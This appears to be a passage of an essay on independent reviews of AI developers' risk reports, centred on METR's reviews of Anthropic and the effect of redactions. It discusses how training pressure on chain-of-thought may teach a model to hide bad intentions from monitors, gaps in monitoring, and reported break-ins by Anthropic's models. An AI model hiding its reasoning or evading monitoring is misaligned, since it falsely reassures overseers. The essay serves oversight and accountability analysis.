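METR may have improved the report more through its questions than through its verdict on the redactions. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning.

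Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No redaction rule would have caught an honest mistake like this, because nobody at Anthropic was hiding it.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had interviewed only one, who broadly confirmed the answers. If one employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, METR would have a 10% chance of finding out by interviewing one employee at random, and would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance. Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain private.

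### What METR concluded in October 2026

METR reviewed the August 2026 report in parts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the risk that a model would pursue goals its developer did not intend and cause serious harm. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access the company had since promised to independent evaluators.

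Anthropic could redact any part of the text by Jurkovic and colleagues or veto its publication, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method after feedback from the company, and say they changed none of their conclusions during this process.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

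These conclusions are compatible, because a model could have dangerous goals and still lack the ability to act on them without being caught. But an argument from limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable, while good evidence about a model's goals or the safeguards around it might last longer. Someone who read only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss this difference.

The most important finding for judging redaction was that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Those examples concerned a step in the argument for one of the report's main claims, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment.

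This is the reverse of Tesla's case, where the withheld narratives mostly made its robotaxis look better. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the examples to look good. It had a plausible security reason, and it showed them to a reviewer who could describe their effect. But a reader who knew only the stated reason could not have told whether the withheld examples made Anthropic look better or worse.

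### What a careful reader could have worked out

The public version included unflattering material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comments on sections about exposing models' reasoning to pressure from grading, training directly on misaligned behaviour, and running agents without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. A careful reader of those sections could have doubted that Anthropic had ruled out misalignment, but still judged from published capability tests that the models probably couldn't yet cause a catastrophe on their own.

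Such a reader would therefore probably have reached METR's overall verdict and some of its criticism from the public version. The public version fails the same-conclusion test on monitoring, because the reader would have known the monitoring had gaps but would probably have trusted it too much.

In an earlier review, weak evidence was a bigger problem than missing text. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

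Anthropic had drawn on a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Publishing the full survey would not have made it more convincing. METR still agreed with Anthropic because later tests, including its own, had shown the model's limits, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

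| METR's review | Subject | Verdict on catastrophic risk | Where a reader had to rely on METR or other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | Withheld details helped extend the conclusion to Opus 4.1 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low | The report's own evidence was inadequate, but later tests helped |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models as of July 2026 | Low, as a best guess | Withheld examples showed weaker monitoring |
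| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of July 2026 | Low | An early warning threshold may already have been crossed |

Outsiders can't calculate the share of text removed across these reports, and METR mentions the scale only occasionally. For a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages withheld from the public. The redactions in the 2025 pilot suggest that five short passages could matter more than a hundred pages.

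### More access led to more redaction

METR got much wider access for its next reviews, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It received extensive internal data as well as a private version of the risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

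The terms had also improved. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from METR's text, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that might speed up rival developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been withheld.

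October's review had no redactions and November's assessment had many, but the reviewers had different access. The October reviewers worked only from a report, while METR's November team examined Anthropic's internal data. A reviewer who sees more of a company's valuable secrets will have more evidence it can't publish, so the increase in redactions doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive. Judging companies by their redaction counts would favor those that showed their reviewers least.

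Anthropic's stated reason also mixes commercial and public safety grounds. Withholding information that would speed up a rival protects Anthropic's business, but it might also protect the public by keeping AI development from becoming faster and less safe everywhere. Readers can't tell from the published reason which ground justified a particular redaction.

An unredacted review works best when the hidden evidence has an obvious meaning. Suppose a developer withheld the 30 failures in 400 tests from the earlier example and published only a statement that the risk was acceptable. A reviewer could say that the failure rate was higher than most readers would expect, and another competent reviewer would probably agree. Readers still wouldn't know whether the rate was 7.5% or 25%, but they would know to be more worried.

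Evidence about the speed of AI research is harder to summarise in this way. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material, but readers have only METR's conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a similar argument about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also lets readers tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

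Cotra also challenges the commercial case for secrecy. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly through publication. If Anthropic hides a good monitoring method from its rivals, their models may be less safe. This argument is convincing for safety techniques, but much less so for methods that mainly make training faster. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, for instance, explained its method but did not include its prompts or code.

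### The developer chooses the reviewer

The main objection to this remedy is that Anthropic invited METR and set the terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties to a client would generally have to recuse themselves.

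The essay responded to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak in the most important respect, because a bank, unlike an AI company with embedded evaluators, can't send its supervisors away. The EU's AI Office, which receives full model reports by right, is closer to a bank supervisor, although it tells the public much less than METR does.

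METR's October review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The review called Anthropic's report far from adequate, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but let it appear without redactions and with its conclusions intact. However, one harsh review can't show how a veto would work in general, because readers never learn about the reviews a company blocks. The November terms were better in this respect, since METR could at least disclose that redactions had affected its findings.

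The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so when the article appeared. A reviewer chosen by the trust would be more independent of management, though not of Anthropic as a whole.

A review can reveal new facts even if the reviewer has no legal power, because the company has to assemble its records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

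Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had found the missing transcripts before METR read them. Requiring a company to hand over a complete file can therefore be useful even when the reviewer is understaffed, if the company takes the request seriously.

### Other companies, and the OpenAI dismissals

The nearest equivalent at other developers is a joint exercise in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against the companies' wishes. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control.

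The public report states that none of the four companies had redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Readers couldn't learn this from the redaction marks alone. OpenAI also took part in a later exercise, in which METR found several new weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

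These arrangements depend on employees being willing to talk to the reviewer. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

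The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material for a project with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

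Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether anyone broke a reasonable rule. A company is entitled to protect secrets that an evaluator doesn't need, and inviting METR to do a review did not make every disclosure to it acceptable. But the researchers also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, the evaluator will learn less, and readers of its published review will see no redaction where that information is missing.

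Clear written rules on what staff may tell a reviewer would protect both sides. METR's 2025 agreement with Anthropic partly addressed this by letting METR contact employees privately and interview them one to one. SB 53 helps less because it protects certain employees who take concerns to the attorney general, and METR is not a public authority.
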